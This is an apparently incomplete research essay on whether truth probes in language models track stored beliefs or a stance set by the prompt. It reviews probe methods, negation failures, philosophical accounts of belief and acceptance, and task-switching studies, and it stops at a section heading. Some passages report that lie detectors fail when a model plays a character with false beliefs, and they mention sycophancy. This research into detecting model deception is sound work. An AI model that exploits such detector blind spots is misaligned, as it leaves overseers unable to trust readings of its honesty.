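# Do Truth Probes Read a Model's Beliefs or a Stance Set by the Prompt?

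## How a truth probe is built and where the prompt enters

A truth probe is a small classifier that sorts true statements from false ones using a language model's internal state. Its input is a list of numbers copied from the network while the model processes a statement. Its output is a score, which should be high for "The city of Paris is in France" and low for "The city of Paris is in Japan". Most probes are linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights form a vector called the truth direction, and the score measures how far the model's state lies along it.

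Interest in these probes grew from 2022 on, largely out of worry about false output. Models sometimes produce a false sentence because they lack the relevant fact, and sometimes even though their internal state carries it. A working probe might distinguish these cases, which the output alone can't do. Several researchers who built the early probes described them as reading the model's beliefs, and that description remained in use. But a model's internal state also depends on its prompt, the text that a user or experimenter supplies, so a probe could be detecting something the prompt introduced.

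### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries. Each layer adds to a token's vector twice, first through an attention step that brings in information from other tokens and then through a feed-forward network that processes the result. The running total of these additions is called the residual stream. In most of this literature, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

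In these models, information moves only forward through the text. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The earth is round." The vector at "The" can't contain anything about the words after it, but the vector at "round" can draw on the whole sentence, so probes usually read the last token. For the same reason, an instruction placed before a statement can change every activation in the statement, but a question placed after it can't change any of them.

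### Fitting the probe

Fitting a truth probe starts with statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates to write statements about cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and comparisons between numbers, along with versions containing "not", "and" or "or". They kept to simple, uncontroversial facts that the models had very likely learned. Because a probe might track plausibility rather than truth, they also made a set of non-factual texts, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. For plain city statements, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated at .85. For negated city statements the correlation was −.63, because the most likely country after a phrase like "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false.

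The next step is to choose which layer and token the probe reads. Marks and Tegmark used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They gave the model two example statements marked TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one position at a time and recorded how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the vectors already encoded the coming word "true" or "false". They chose the second group, and for LLaMA-2-13B they read the full stop at layer 15. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adopted a method that needs less computation.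 It picks the layer where the true and false averages lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class.

The experimenter then centres the activations by subtracting their mean μ from each activation h, which leaves h̃ = h − μ. Centring removes whatever all the statements share. Two ways of finding the direction are common. Logistic regression, in the form that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, adjusts a vector w until

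$$p(\text{true} \mid \tilde h) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other method needs no optimisation at all. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The score is then θ · h̃. Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. If another feature, such as topic, partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts away from the overlap to separate the training examples better, so it may miss the direction along which the model encodes truth. Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference of means for this reason.

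To test whether a probe with thousands of numbers to weigh could produce the distinction between true and false statements by itself, Bao and colleagues randomly scrambled Llama-3.1-8B's weights and fitted four kinds of probe to the result. All four scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. On the trained model all four reached 1.0, so what the probes find there comes from pretraining.

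### What the scores mean

That scale is the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The following example uses six statements with invented scores.

| Statement | Score | As it stands | With "not" inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 2.0 | true | false |
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | 1.1 | true | false |
| Chicago is in Canada | 0.4 | false | true |
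| Toronto is in Canada | −0.3 | true | false |
| Tokyo is in Poland | −0.9 | false | true |
| Lima is in Egypt | −1.7 | false | true |

There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement scores higher in eight of them (the exception is that Toronto scores lower than Chicago), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Inserting "not" into every sentence flips all the labels. If the scores don't change, the true statement now scores higher in only one of the nine pairs, and the AUROC falls to 1/9, or about 0.11.

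With a score of 0.11, the probe still sorts the negated statements as well as it sorted the plain ones, but in reverse order. Anyone who knew this in advance could reverse the sign and get 0.89. A probe that had lost the information would score about 0.5.

Unlike accuracy, AUROC also doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. With a cut-off at zero, the probe gets four of the six plain statements right. Suppose a new prompt adds 3 to every score. All six statements now count as true and accuracy drops to half, but their order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89. A fall in accuracy under a new prompt may therefore only mean that all the scores shifted together. Transfer is how well a probe works, without refitting, on a task, topic or prompt other than the one it was fitted on.

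### The early claims

The first prominent method used no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". One version of each pair has to be true. They then searched for a direction along which the two versions get opposite scores. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two versions, the quantity to minimise, averaged over all pairs, is

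$$\left[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to one, and the second penalises the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. The method first centres the "Yes" versions and the "No" versions separately, because otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", and the reported accuracies use the better of the two labellings.

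The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues presented it as a search for a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge", and they ran an early test of whether a prompt could disturb it by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each item. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging but limited, because the wrong answers barely affected most of the other models and so hardly tested the probe. Once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the search also settles on the next most prominent contrast, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this need not be knowledge.

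Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to training with labels. They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, trained a small non-linear network on the activations, and always tested it on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the model. One of these models, OPT-6.7b, averaged about 54% when it was given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether each sentence was true. Azaria and Mitchell argued that holding out the topic forces the classifier to extract the model's "internal belief". That conclusion seems too strong, because holding out a topic rules out only features peculiar to one topic. The classifier could still use anything the six topics share, and nearly all the sentences were short and affirmative.

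Marks and Tegmark ran a harder test of transfer. In their two larger models, probes fitted on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy, which is hard to explain by shared wording. Probes fitted on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance wherever truth and probability diverge. Marks and Tegmark also changed the models' TRUE or FALSE answers by shifting activations along the probe direction, an experiment discussed later under interventions. They acknowledged that because their data contained only uncontroversial facts, it could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

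*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation for why a network trained to predict text would develop a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, then keeping track of which kind has come so far helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later, over a longer stretch of training, linearly separated true statements from false ones. If real models learned the direction in the same way, it was tied from the start to whether nearby statements were true, and it would be a little surprising if the surrounding text had no effect on it.

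### The trouble with "not"

The first serious warning about truth probes came when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on held-out scientific facts, depending on the layer, but fell to between 37% and 41% on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated statements about companies, it was 43% to 56%. Adding the company negations and the original scientific facts to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one such feature could be how closely the words are associated, since "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

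In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, gave the failure a geometry. On their account true and false statements separate within a plane, which two directions span. The general direction t_G separates true from false whatever the wording. The polarity direction t_P also separates them, but it flips for negated statements. Write τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The account then comes to roughly

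$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Among affirmative statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe fitted on them points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements the averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap that the probe sees there is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

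The probe transfers to negated statements if the general direction is longer than the polarity direction. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance on negated statements, and if the polarity direction is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones, as in the table above.

Fitting a probe on both affirmative and negated statements makes the polarity terms cancel. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes the resulting method. It finds the truth direction by least squares on centred activations, finds a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, and then classifies statements by their coordinates along the two directions. Bürger and colleagues report that a linear classifier reached 93.8% accuracy in 52 scenarios where a model itself produced the lies.

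Bürger and colleagues looked at a single layer, but the balance between the two directions changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes fitted on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, which means they almost perfectly reversed true and false. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.1. By layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. This matches the algebra, in which the reversal fades as the general direction grows relative to the polarity direction. Marks and Tegmark had already seen something similar in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements were opposed at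 first, then orthogonal, and finally aligned. These results suggest that the plane is an intermediate stage in the model's computation.

Bao and colleagues attribute the negation failure to the model. In their tests, transfer from affirmative to negated statements failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of layer may explain some of that pattern, since they read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. But it can't easily explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they read the last few of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, where the polarity direction should have faded if it changes across layers as it does in the newer Llama. Their result is more likely due to an older and weaker model, though nobody seems to have rerun their test layer by layer.

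A common direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes fitted on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, and that probes fitted on sycophancy fail on factual truth. But when they fitted one probe on all the kinds of truth they studied, they got a direction that works across them.

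### Where the prompt gets in

If one "not" can turn a ranking upside down, a paragraph of instructions might do a good deal more. It has several ways in.

An experimenter can fit a probe with or without a prompt. Azaria and Mitchell gave the model bare sentences, while Burns and colleagues put every item in a question, with 8 to 13 wordings per dataset. Marks and Tegmark used a prompt asking for a TRUE or FALSE verdict to locate the important activations, then dropped it before fitting so that nothing primed the model to consider truth. A direction fitted on bare sentences may differ from one fitted while the model is answering a question, and Poulis and colleagues found that asking whether a statement is correct does change the direction.

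The prompt also determines the last token, which is the full stop after a bare statement and the colon after a prompt that ends in "Answer:". At the colon, the model is about to produce a verdict. Marks and Tegmark's patching showed that the activations at the end of their prompt already encoded the next word. A probe at that position could score perfectly by reading the upcoming answer, which may differ from what the model would treat as true in other settings.

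The prompt also enters when someone applies the finished probe. A frozen probe, fitted once and used unchanged under a new prompt, can fail because the prompt shifted all the scores or because it reordered them. A refitted probe, trained again under the new prompt, can succeed in both cases and so hide the change. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many existing probes fail when a prompt has the model play a character with false beliefs.

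Levinstein and Herrmann remarked that no prompt, however clever, can reveal what a model really thinks, because anything in the input can affect the response. Probes seemed to avoid this problem because they read the model's internal activations instead of its output, but the prompt affects those activations too. The score of a probe that separates true from false claims might therefore track a stored belief, which is a lasting disposition in the model's weights to treat a claim as true across tasks and contexts. Or it might track an evaluative stance, which is a temporary state set up by the prompt that determines whether the model judges the claim, by what standard and from whose point of view.

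## Belief, acceptance and evaluative stance

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, whether or not the believer is thinking about it at the time. For example, most people believe that they have heads, though they rarely think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two main views of what belief is. Representationalists hold that a believer's mind contains a representation of the claim, which is available for reasoning and planning. Dispositionalists hold that belief is a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, so someone who believes a claim tends to agree with it when asked, rely on it in plans and show surprise if it turns out false. On the dispositionalist view, an alien that behaved just like a human would have beliefs regardless of what was in its head.

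The notion of a stored belief, a disposition in the model's weights, draws on both accounts. But a probe can detect that disposition only if the disposition also leaves a readable trace in the activations, and a dispositionalist has no particular reason to expect one.

People's behaviour can also fail to match their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. A harder case is someone who speaks, plans and argues from a claim she thinks is false.

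### A lawyer and her client

Suppose a lawyer has read the file and believes that her client stole the money. She says in court that he is innocent and builds her argument on that claim, but drops it at brunch with friends. Soter uses a case like this in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* to separate belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to rely on it as a premise in reasoning and action, which a person can do for professional or moral reasons without thinking the claim likely.

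L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in 1989. In the definition that Soter quotes, accepting a claim means having a policy of treating it as a premise, either everywhere or only in certain settings. For Cohen, people choose what to accept but not what to believe. Belief also has degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing. The lawyer may be only 80% sure that her client is guilty, but in court she treats him as fully innocent.

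Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. Bratman also denies that such acceptance is mere supposition or pretence.

Cohen and Bratman differ on the ordinary case. Cohen holds that people accept whatever they use as a premise, including what they believe, while Bratman treats beliefs as a default background that acceptance adjusts. If Cohen's account fits language models, a probe could find acceptance under every prompt, and one fitted on plain statements may have been detecting it from the start. If Bratman's account fits, a plain prompt reveals the model's default beliefs, and only special prompts lead to an adjustment. Nobody has shown that models have such a default, though much of the early probing work seems to assume it.

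Building on Bratman, Soter proposes that a person who accepts a claim blocks the contrary belief from having its usual effects and redirects her reasoning to fit what she has accepted. This takes effort, so she may slip back into relying on the belief when she is tired or distracted. Someone who never slipped could behave exactly like a believer even though her mental processes were quite different, which is a good reason to look inside a model as well as at its output. If a network did something similar, the belief would still be present at some layer, a later step would keep it from reaching the output, and a probe in the right place could find it. But the prompt might instead change the computation before the model has worked out whether the claim is true, in which case there would be no blocked belief for a probe to find.

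The lawyer's words in court are weak evidence of what she believes, because her job requires her to say them. A speaker who asserts a sentence normally presents herself as believing it, unlike someone who reads it aloud. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' judgements reflect this difference, using sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They told the models either that a speaker had said this sincerely or that she was reading the first half off a worksheet and adding her own comment. With reasoning switched on, the models judged the sentence sensible 53 percentage points more often in the worksheet version, compared with an increase of only 6 points for an ordinary sentence. The models' judgements therefore depend on what the speaker is doing as well as on her words, although Zheng and colleagues conclude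 that the models apply a remembered rule about such sentences and don't reason about the speaker's state of mind.

Acceptance is the closest concept in philosophy to an evaluative stance, but it differs in two ways. People choose what to accept, whereas a prompt can put a model into a stance without the model choosing anything. Acceptance also concerns one claim at a time, while a stance applies to every claim that comes up under the prompt. A lawyer's taking on a client's defence is more like a stance, and accepting the client's innocence is one result of it.

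### Three tests for factual belief

*Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (Van Leeuwen, 2014) offers tests that separate ordinary belief from imagining, hypothesis and acceptance. The most important one here is independence of the practical setting, which an attitude passes if it guides behaviour in every setting where its content is relevant. Van Leeuwen's beliefs about Napoleon don't affect how he orders a pizza, but they would if the shop gave a discount for Napoleon trivia. Imagining that he is Napoleon wouldn't help him there, because imaginings don't guide action outside make-believe.

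Beliefs also remain active while another attitude guides behavior. In an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten that Van Leeuwen describes, adults and children pretended that a piece of Playdough was a cookie, and then the adults actually bit into it. The children were surprised, so they had still believed throughout the game that it was Playdough.

The lawyer's belief that her client is guilty passes the same test. It guides her even in the courtroom, where she avoids calling the one witness who saw him at the safe. Her acceptance of his innocence guides what she says in court but doesn't influence her at brunch.

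The second test is what Van Leeuwen calls cognitive governance. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat goes on to imagine it sinking, because they believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. Their beliefs shape what they imagine, but imagining the statue sinking doesn't lead them to believe that it is at the bottom of the sea. Similarly, the lawyer may use what she knows about locks and offices to reason that if her client is innocent, someone else had the key, without coming to believe that someone else was the thief.

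Beliefs also respond to evidence involuntarily. If the lawyer saw footage of her client at an airport at the time of the theft, she would stop believing he was guilty. She would, however, go on accepting his innocence for as long as she chose to keep the case, even if she saw footage of him opening the safe.

All three tests have counterparts for a model. An experimenter can change the task and see whether a probe's reading persists, put a false premise into a story and check whether it affects claims about the real world, or add evidence and see whether the reading changes accordingly. A reading that changes with instructions but not with evidence looks like acceptance. Soter notes that some philosophers think even people's beliefs depend on context, because belief is fragmented and different situations draw on different fragments, though probably none of them would say that people choose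 which fragment to use.

### Requirements for a belief representation

People show their beliefs partly through what they do, but a chat model produces little except text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), whose earlier tests exposed the problem with negation, therefore look for belief inside the network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

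*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. *Coherence* means that the readings are close to logically consistent, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. *Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across subjects. If the model stored truth along the same line for cities and for numbers but in opposite directions, that would count as two methods. *Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone asks a model what to carry in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

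These requirements only partly cover changes of prompt. A probe fails coherence if its reading changes when the same claim is reworded, but an instruction to lie, or to count the words in a sentence, doesn't reword the claim. Uniformity concerns subject matter, and a probe could read claims about cities, numbers and chemistry perfectly under one prompt and fail on all of them under another. An experimenter can measure accuracy and use again under each new prompt, but neither requires the results to agree across prompts.

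So the four requirements, as written, don't rule out a probe that meets them all under one prompt and fails them under the next. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a model may update its beliefs temporarily as it reads a prompt, and they leave open what kind of stability over time to require. The obvious extension is to require uniformity across prompts, at least those that carry no evidence about the claim. Most of the disagreement over belief and stance is about whether any known probe meets that extra requirement.

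### What reaches the probe

A probe never sees a stored belief directly, because the weights don't produce an activation until the model has some text to process. Write W for the weights, s for the statement and c for everything else in the prompt. The activation is then some function F of all three, and the probe's reading is

$$r(c, s) = \theta \cdot \left(F_W(c, s) - \mu\right)$$

The problem remains when c is empty. A model given a bare sentence still processes it in some way, most likely by continuing it as if it came from a document, and that is also a context. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to scanning the brains of people who are contemplating a claim, and people in a scanner are also always doing some task.

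What an experimenter can do is hold the statement fixed and vary the prompt. Given readings for many statements under many prompts, it is always possible to split them into three parts:

$$r(c, s) = b(s) + a(c) + i(c, s)$$

Here b(s) is the statement's average reading over all the prompts, and a(c) is the amount by which a prompt raises or lowers every reading equally. The remainder, i(c, s), is the additional effect of a particular prompt on a particular statement's reading. Even a large a(c) does not change the AUROC, because only i(c, s) can change the order of the statements under a new prompt. If the probe reads belief, i(c, s) should be small whenever the change of prompt gives the model no reason to change its beliefs.

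Rewording the request, asking the model to translate the statement instead of judging it, or telling it to give wrong answers shouldn't change a belief reading. The lawyer's belief wouldn't change under the equivalent of any of these. But a credible report in the prompt that a bridge has closed should lower the belief reading for "the bridge is open". A prompt can also change what a sentence is about. After the first page of a fantasy novel, "dragons breathe fire" is no longer a claim about the real world, so a new reading needn't mean that any belief has changed.

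Real prompts often combine a signal of what the user wants to hear with evidence about the answer. A user who writes "As a chemist, I'm sure the answer is B" reveals which answer he would like, but he is also offering testimony that may well be right.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about truth probes can put the case like this:

1. A change of instructions doesn't change what a model believes.
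2. A change of instructions does change what truth probes read.
3. If a probe read belief, its reading would change only when the belief did.
4. So truth probes don't read belief.

People usually leave out the third step, but the argument doesn't work without it.

The evidence for the second premise is fairly good for particular probes. Poulis and colleagues found that asking for a verdict changes the truth direction, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes fail when the model plays a character with false beliefs. But in a weak test, wrong answers placed earlier in the prompt hardly affected the unsupervised probe of Burns and colleagues. The premise also covers prompts that shift every score by the same amount, while the sceptic needs cases where the order of the scores changes. And the failure of one frozen probe doesn't show that every direction in the network would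 fail, since a probe fitted under many prompts at once might find a more stable direction.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, dispute the first premise, arguing that a prompt can change the belief itself. In one test, a system prompt told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. They found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this. Strong contrary evidence and prompts close to a jailbreak worked, but ordinary questioning didn't. The effect was absent when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", and in the elaborate scenarios of an honesty benchmark, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to call itself Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a probe that scored "I am Qwen" as true would be reading the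 belief correctly, and labelling the statement a lie would be wrong.

This is a serious objection, but the example suits it unusually well. A model can't inspect itself to find out which company made it, and in normal use it learns its name and job from the system prompt. "You are Qwen" is therefore evidence as well as an instruction, unlike a prompt that tells the model to answer as if Paris were in Japan. The contrast with "pretend" also has another possible explanation. Telling a model to pretend implies that the pretence can end, and an obedient model might drop it sooner for that reason alone. Smith and colleagues themselves point out why such cases are hard to settle. Observers usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming that it wants food or safety, but nobody knows what, if anything, a language model wants, so a change in its answers could come from a new belief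 or from a new goal.

There is also evidence that irrelevant text can affect a model's confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo science questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. Its average confidence was 0.85 with no supporting passage and 0.94 with a helpful one. With a passage taken from a different question, confidence fell to 0.71 and accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. By the Bayesian standard the paper applies, an irrelevant passage should not change the model's confidence. Either the model's beliefs are less stable than the first premise requires, or its stated confidence is a poor guide to them. The model may have taken the passage as a hint that the answer should be found there, which would make the drop an effect of stance. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and a current one might ignore the passage.

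Much of this disagreement comes from using "belief" in two senses. A stored belief belongs to the weights, which a prompt doesn't alter, so the first premise is true by definition for stored beliefs. Smith and colleagues describe something closer to a current belief, which is what the model takes to be true at this point in the conversation. A prompt can plainly change that. But the third premise is much more plausible for current beliefs than for stored ones, because a stored disposition doesn't have to show itself in every situation. Glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, and a model may still have a disposition to treat "Paris is in France" as true when a particular prompt keeps that disposition from operating. The sceptic needs a single sense of belief that makes both premises true, and it's not clear that there is one.

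A defender of probes can use this reply only up to a point, because a state has to operate across tasks and contexts to count as a stored belief. If a model treated a claim as true only when someone addressed it as a helpful assistant, and never when it wrote code, made plans or continued a document, it would have no stored belief for the prompt to suppress.

The third premise has a further weakness, which is that an unstable instrument can still carry information. A bathroom scale in a lift that accelerates upwards shows too high a weight, but the reading still depends on the person's mass, and anyone who knows the acceleration can correct for it. Probe readings can go wrong more dramatically than that, because their order can reverse, but even then the belief may be contributing. Let b be +1 if the model treats a claim as true and −1 if it treats it as false. Let q be +1 if the prompt calls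 for the answer "true" and −1 if it calls for "false". Suppose the reading is a weighted sum:

$$r = \alpha b + \beta q$$

Under a prompt that asks for honest answers, q equals b and the readings are ±(α + β). Under an instruction to answer falsely, q equals −b and the readings are ±(α − β). If α = 1 and β = 2, readings for claims the model treats as true go from +3 to −1, and readings for claims it treats as false go from −3 to +1. If the model has its facts right, the AUROC drops from 1 to 0. The readings still reflect belief, even though this drop looks like a complete failure to read it, because adding the two readings for each claim gives +2 for everything the model treats as true and −2 for everything it treats as false.

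Real activations may not combine so neatly. The addition also preserves only what stays the same under both prompts, which might have nothing to do with belief. For example, a probe that detected how often "Paris" and "France" occur together would give a stable reading under any instruction.

Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that a representation can be uniform even if its location in the network varies, as long as researchers have a theory of where to look for each kind of sentence. Similarly, a truth direction that changed with the prompt according to a known rule could count as uniform. Without such a rule, refitting a probe for every prompt shows only that some information about truth is available each time.

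The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too strong. The argument does show that a good score under one kind of prompt is not enough to call a probe's reading a belief, because we would expect the same score if the probe were reading something that usually accompanies belief.

### Rival readings

A high probe score could mean at least six things. The claim may be true in the world, or the model may have a stored belief that it is. The score may follow self-judgement (the model's own verdict when asked whether an answer is correct) or truth within the context, such as the facts of a novel. It may also follow the prescribed answer (the one the instructions call for, whether or not it is true) or the view of a character the model is playing.

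On an easy question under an ordinary prompt, all six readings predict the same score, which is why so many probes look good on lists of capital cities. A conflict case is an item on which two of the readings predict opposite scores, and the simplest way to make one is to change the prompt. However, none of the changes in the table below separates world truth from stored belief. That requires claims about which the model has false beliefs.

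The table gives the predicted score for "The city of Paris is in France", for a model that has this fact right.

| What the probe reads | Told to answer falsely | Asked about a novel in which Paris is in Japan | Told to play a man who wrongly thinks Paris is in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| World truth | High | High | High |
| Stored belief | High | High | High |
| Self-judgement | High, unless the model's verdict is false too | Low, if it judges by the novel | Low, if it judges in character |
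| Truth within the context | High | Low | High, because the man is wrong |
| Prescribed answer | Low | Low | Low |
| A character's view | High, if the assistant counts as the character | Depends on who is speaking | Low |

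## Task sets: judging a statement and merely reading it

An experimenter can change a prompt by asking whether a statement is true, without telling the model to lie or play a character. The question provides no evidence about the statement, so a probe that reads stored belief should give nearly the same reading with or without it. Psychologists have long done something similar with people, giving them the same material under two different instructions.

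### Two tasks with the same characters

A task set is the configuration of attention, rules and responses that prepares someone to do one task rather than another with the same material. A person who sees the digit 7 can report that it's odd or that it's greater than 5. She knows both facts, but her task set determines which one she is ready to report.

Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, measured how switching between task sets affects speed and accuracy. Participants saw a pair of characters such as "A7" in one of four quarters of a screen. In the upper quarters they classified the digit as odd or even, and in the lower quarters they classified the letter as a vowel or a consonant. The pair moved clockwise, so the task changed every two trials and participants always knew which task came next. They were still slower and less accurate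 on the first trial after each change, an effect called the switch cost. The switch cost fell as the pause before the next pair grew to 0.6 seconds, but a large switch cost remained even with 1.2 seconds to prepare. When the task changed every four trials instead of every two, only the first trial of each run was slow.

Monsell (2003), in *Task switching*, attributes part of the switch cost to preparing for the new task and part to carry-over from the old task set, which takes time to fade. Rogers and Monsell found that longer pauses reduced the cost only when the pause stayed the same throughout a block of trials. Fading alone should have reduced it just as much when the pauses varied at random. But Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), in *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, describe experiments in which a cue announces each task, and switch costs still fall when participants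 wait longer before the cue, even though they don't yet know what to prepare for. The material can also evoke a task set by itself, since Rogers and Monsell's participants were slower when the pair included a character that belonged to the other task.

Changing tasks produces a switch cost because it affects how readily people use what they know, not because they briefly forget which numbers are odd. A change of prompt might affect a probe's reading in a similar way. But carry-over works differently in a language model, which starts each new prompt with the same weights and no trace of the last one. An earlier task can affect the model only through text that is still in the prompt.

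### Do people check truth when nobody asks?

Truth might be an exception, because people may judge it without being told to. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann argued for this in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009). In their first two experiments, people with relevant background beliefs rejected false assertions efficiently, even under additional mental load. In the third, participants read true and false sentences but only had to judge whether a word was spelled correctly. Truth was irrelevant to this task, yet false sentences interfered with "yes" responses. In the fourth, true sentences interfered with "no" responses. They called this the epistemic Stroop effect, after the test in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

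In *Can Readers Ignore Implausibility?*, Isberner and Richter (2013) showed participants words that were plausible or implausible in context. For example, "plumber" would be plausible after a sentence about a broken pipe but implausible after one about a broken leg. Participants judged the word's spelling in one experiment and its colour in another. Noticing implausibility could not help with either task, yet it interfered with positive responses in both.

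Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Validating the Truth of Propositions* (2013). Their participants read simple true or false sentences and then responded to the word "true" or "false". The experimenters mixed in a second task, which required either true/false decisions or only comparisons between sentences. People responded faster when the word matched the truth value of the sentence they had just read, but only if the second task required true/false decisions. Under the same condition, brain recordings showed a stronger negative voltage for false sentences from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds after the last word appeared. The N400, a brain response to words that fit badly in meaning, was larger for mismatched sentences in both conditions.

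So people in the comparison condition still understood the sentences well enough to react to odd combinations, but neither measure showed any sign that they were sorting them into true and false. Wiswede and colleagues concluded that truth checking is automatic only when the reader's current goals call for evaluation. In task-switching terms, the true/false decisions created a task set that carried over to neighbouring trials. The spelling and colour tasks may have had a similar effect, since answering "yes" or "no" is itself a kind of evaluation. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the results, though Wiswede and colleagues' measures may also have been too coarse to detect weak checking.

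Early truth probe results seem to show routine checking in models. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, even when the prompt doesn't ask for a judgment. But this shows only that an outside observer can use the activations to tell the statements apart. Richter and colleagues had stronger evidence, because truth affected what their participants did in a task where it was irrelevant. An equivalent test for a model would be to ask whether a sentence is spelled correctly and see whether the probability of "yes" is lower when the sentence is false.

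The N400 result also gives a human parallel to the worry that a stable probe may only be tracking which words go together. In Wiswede and colleagues' experiment, the signal that tracked fit in meaning persisted under both instructions, while the signal that tracked truth did not.

### A task as a vector

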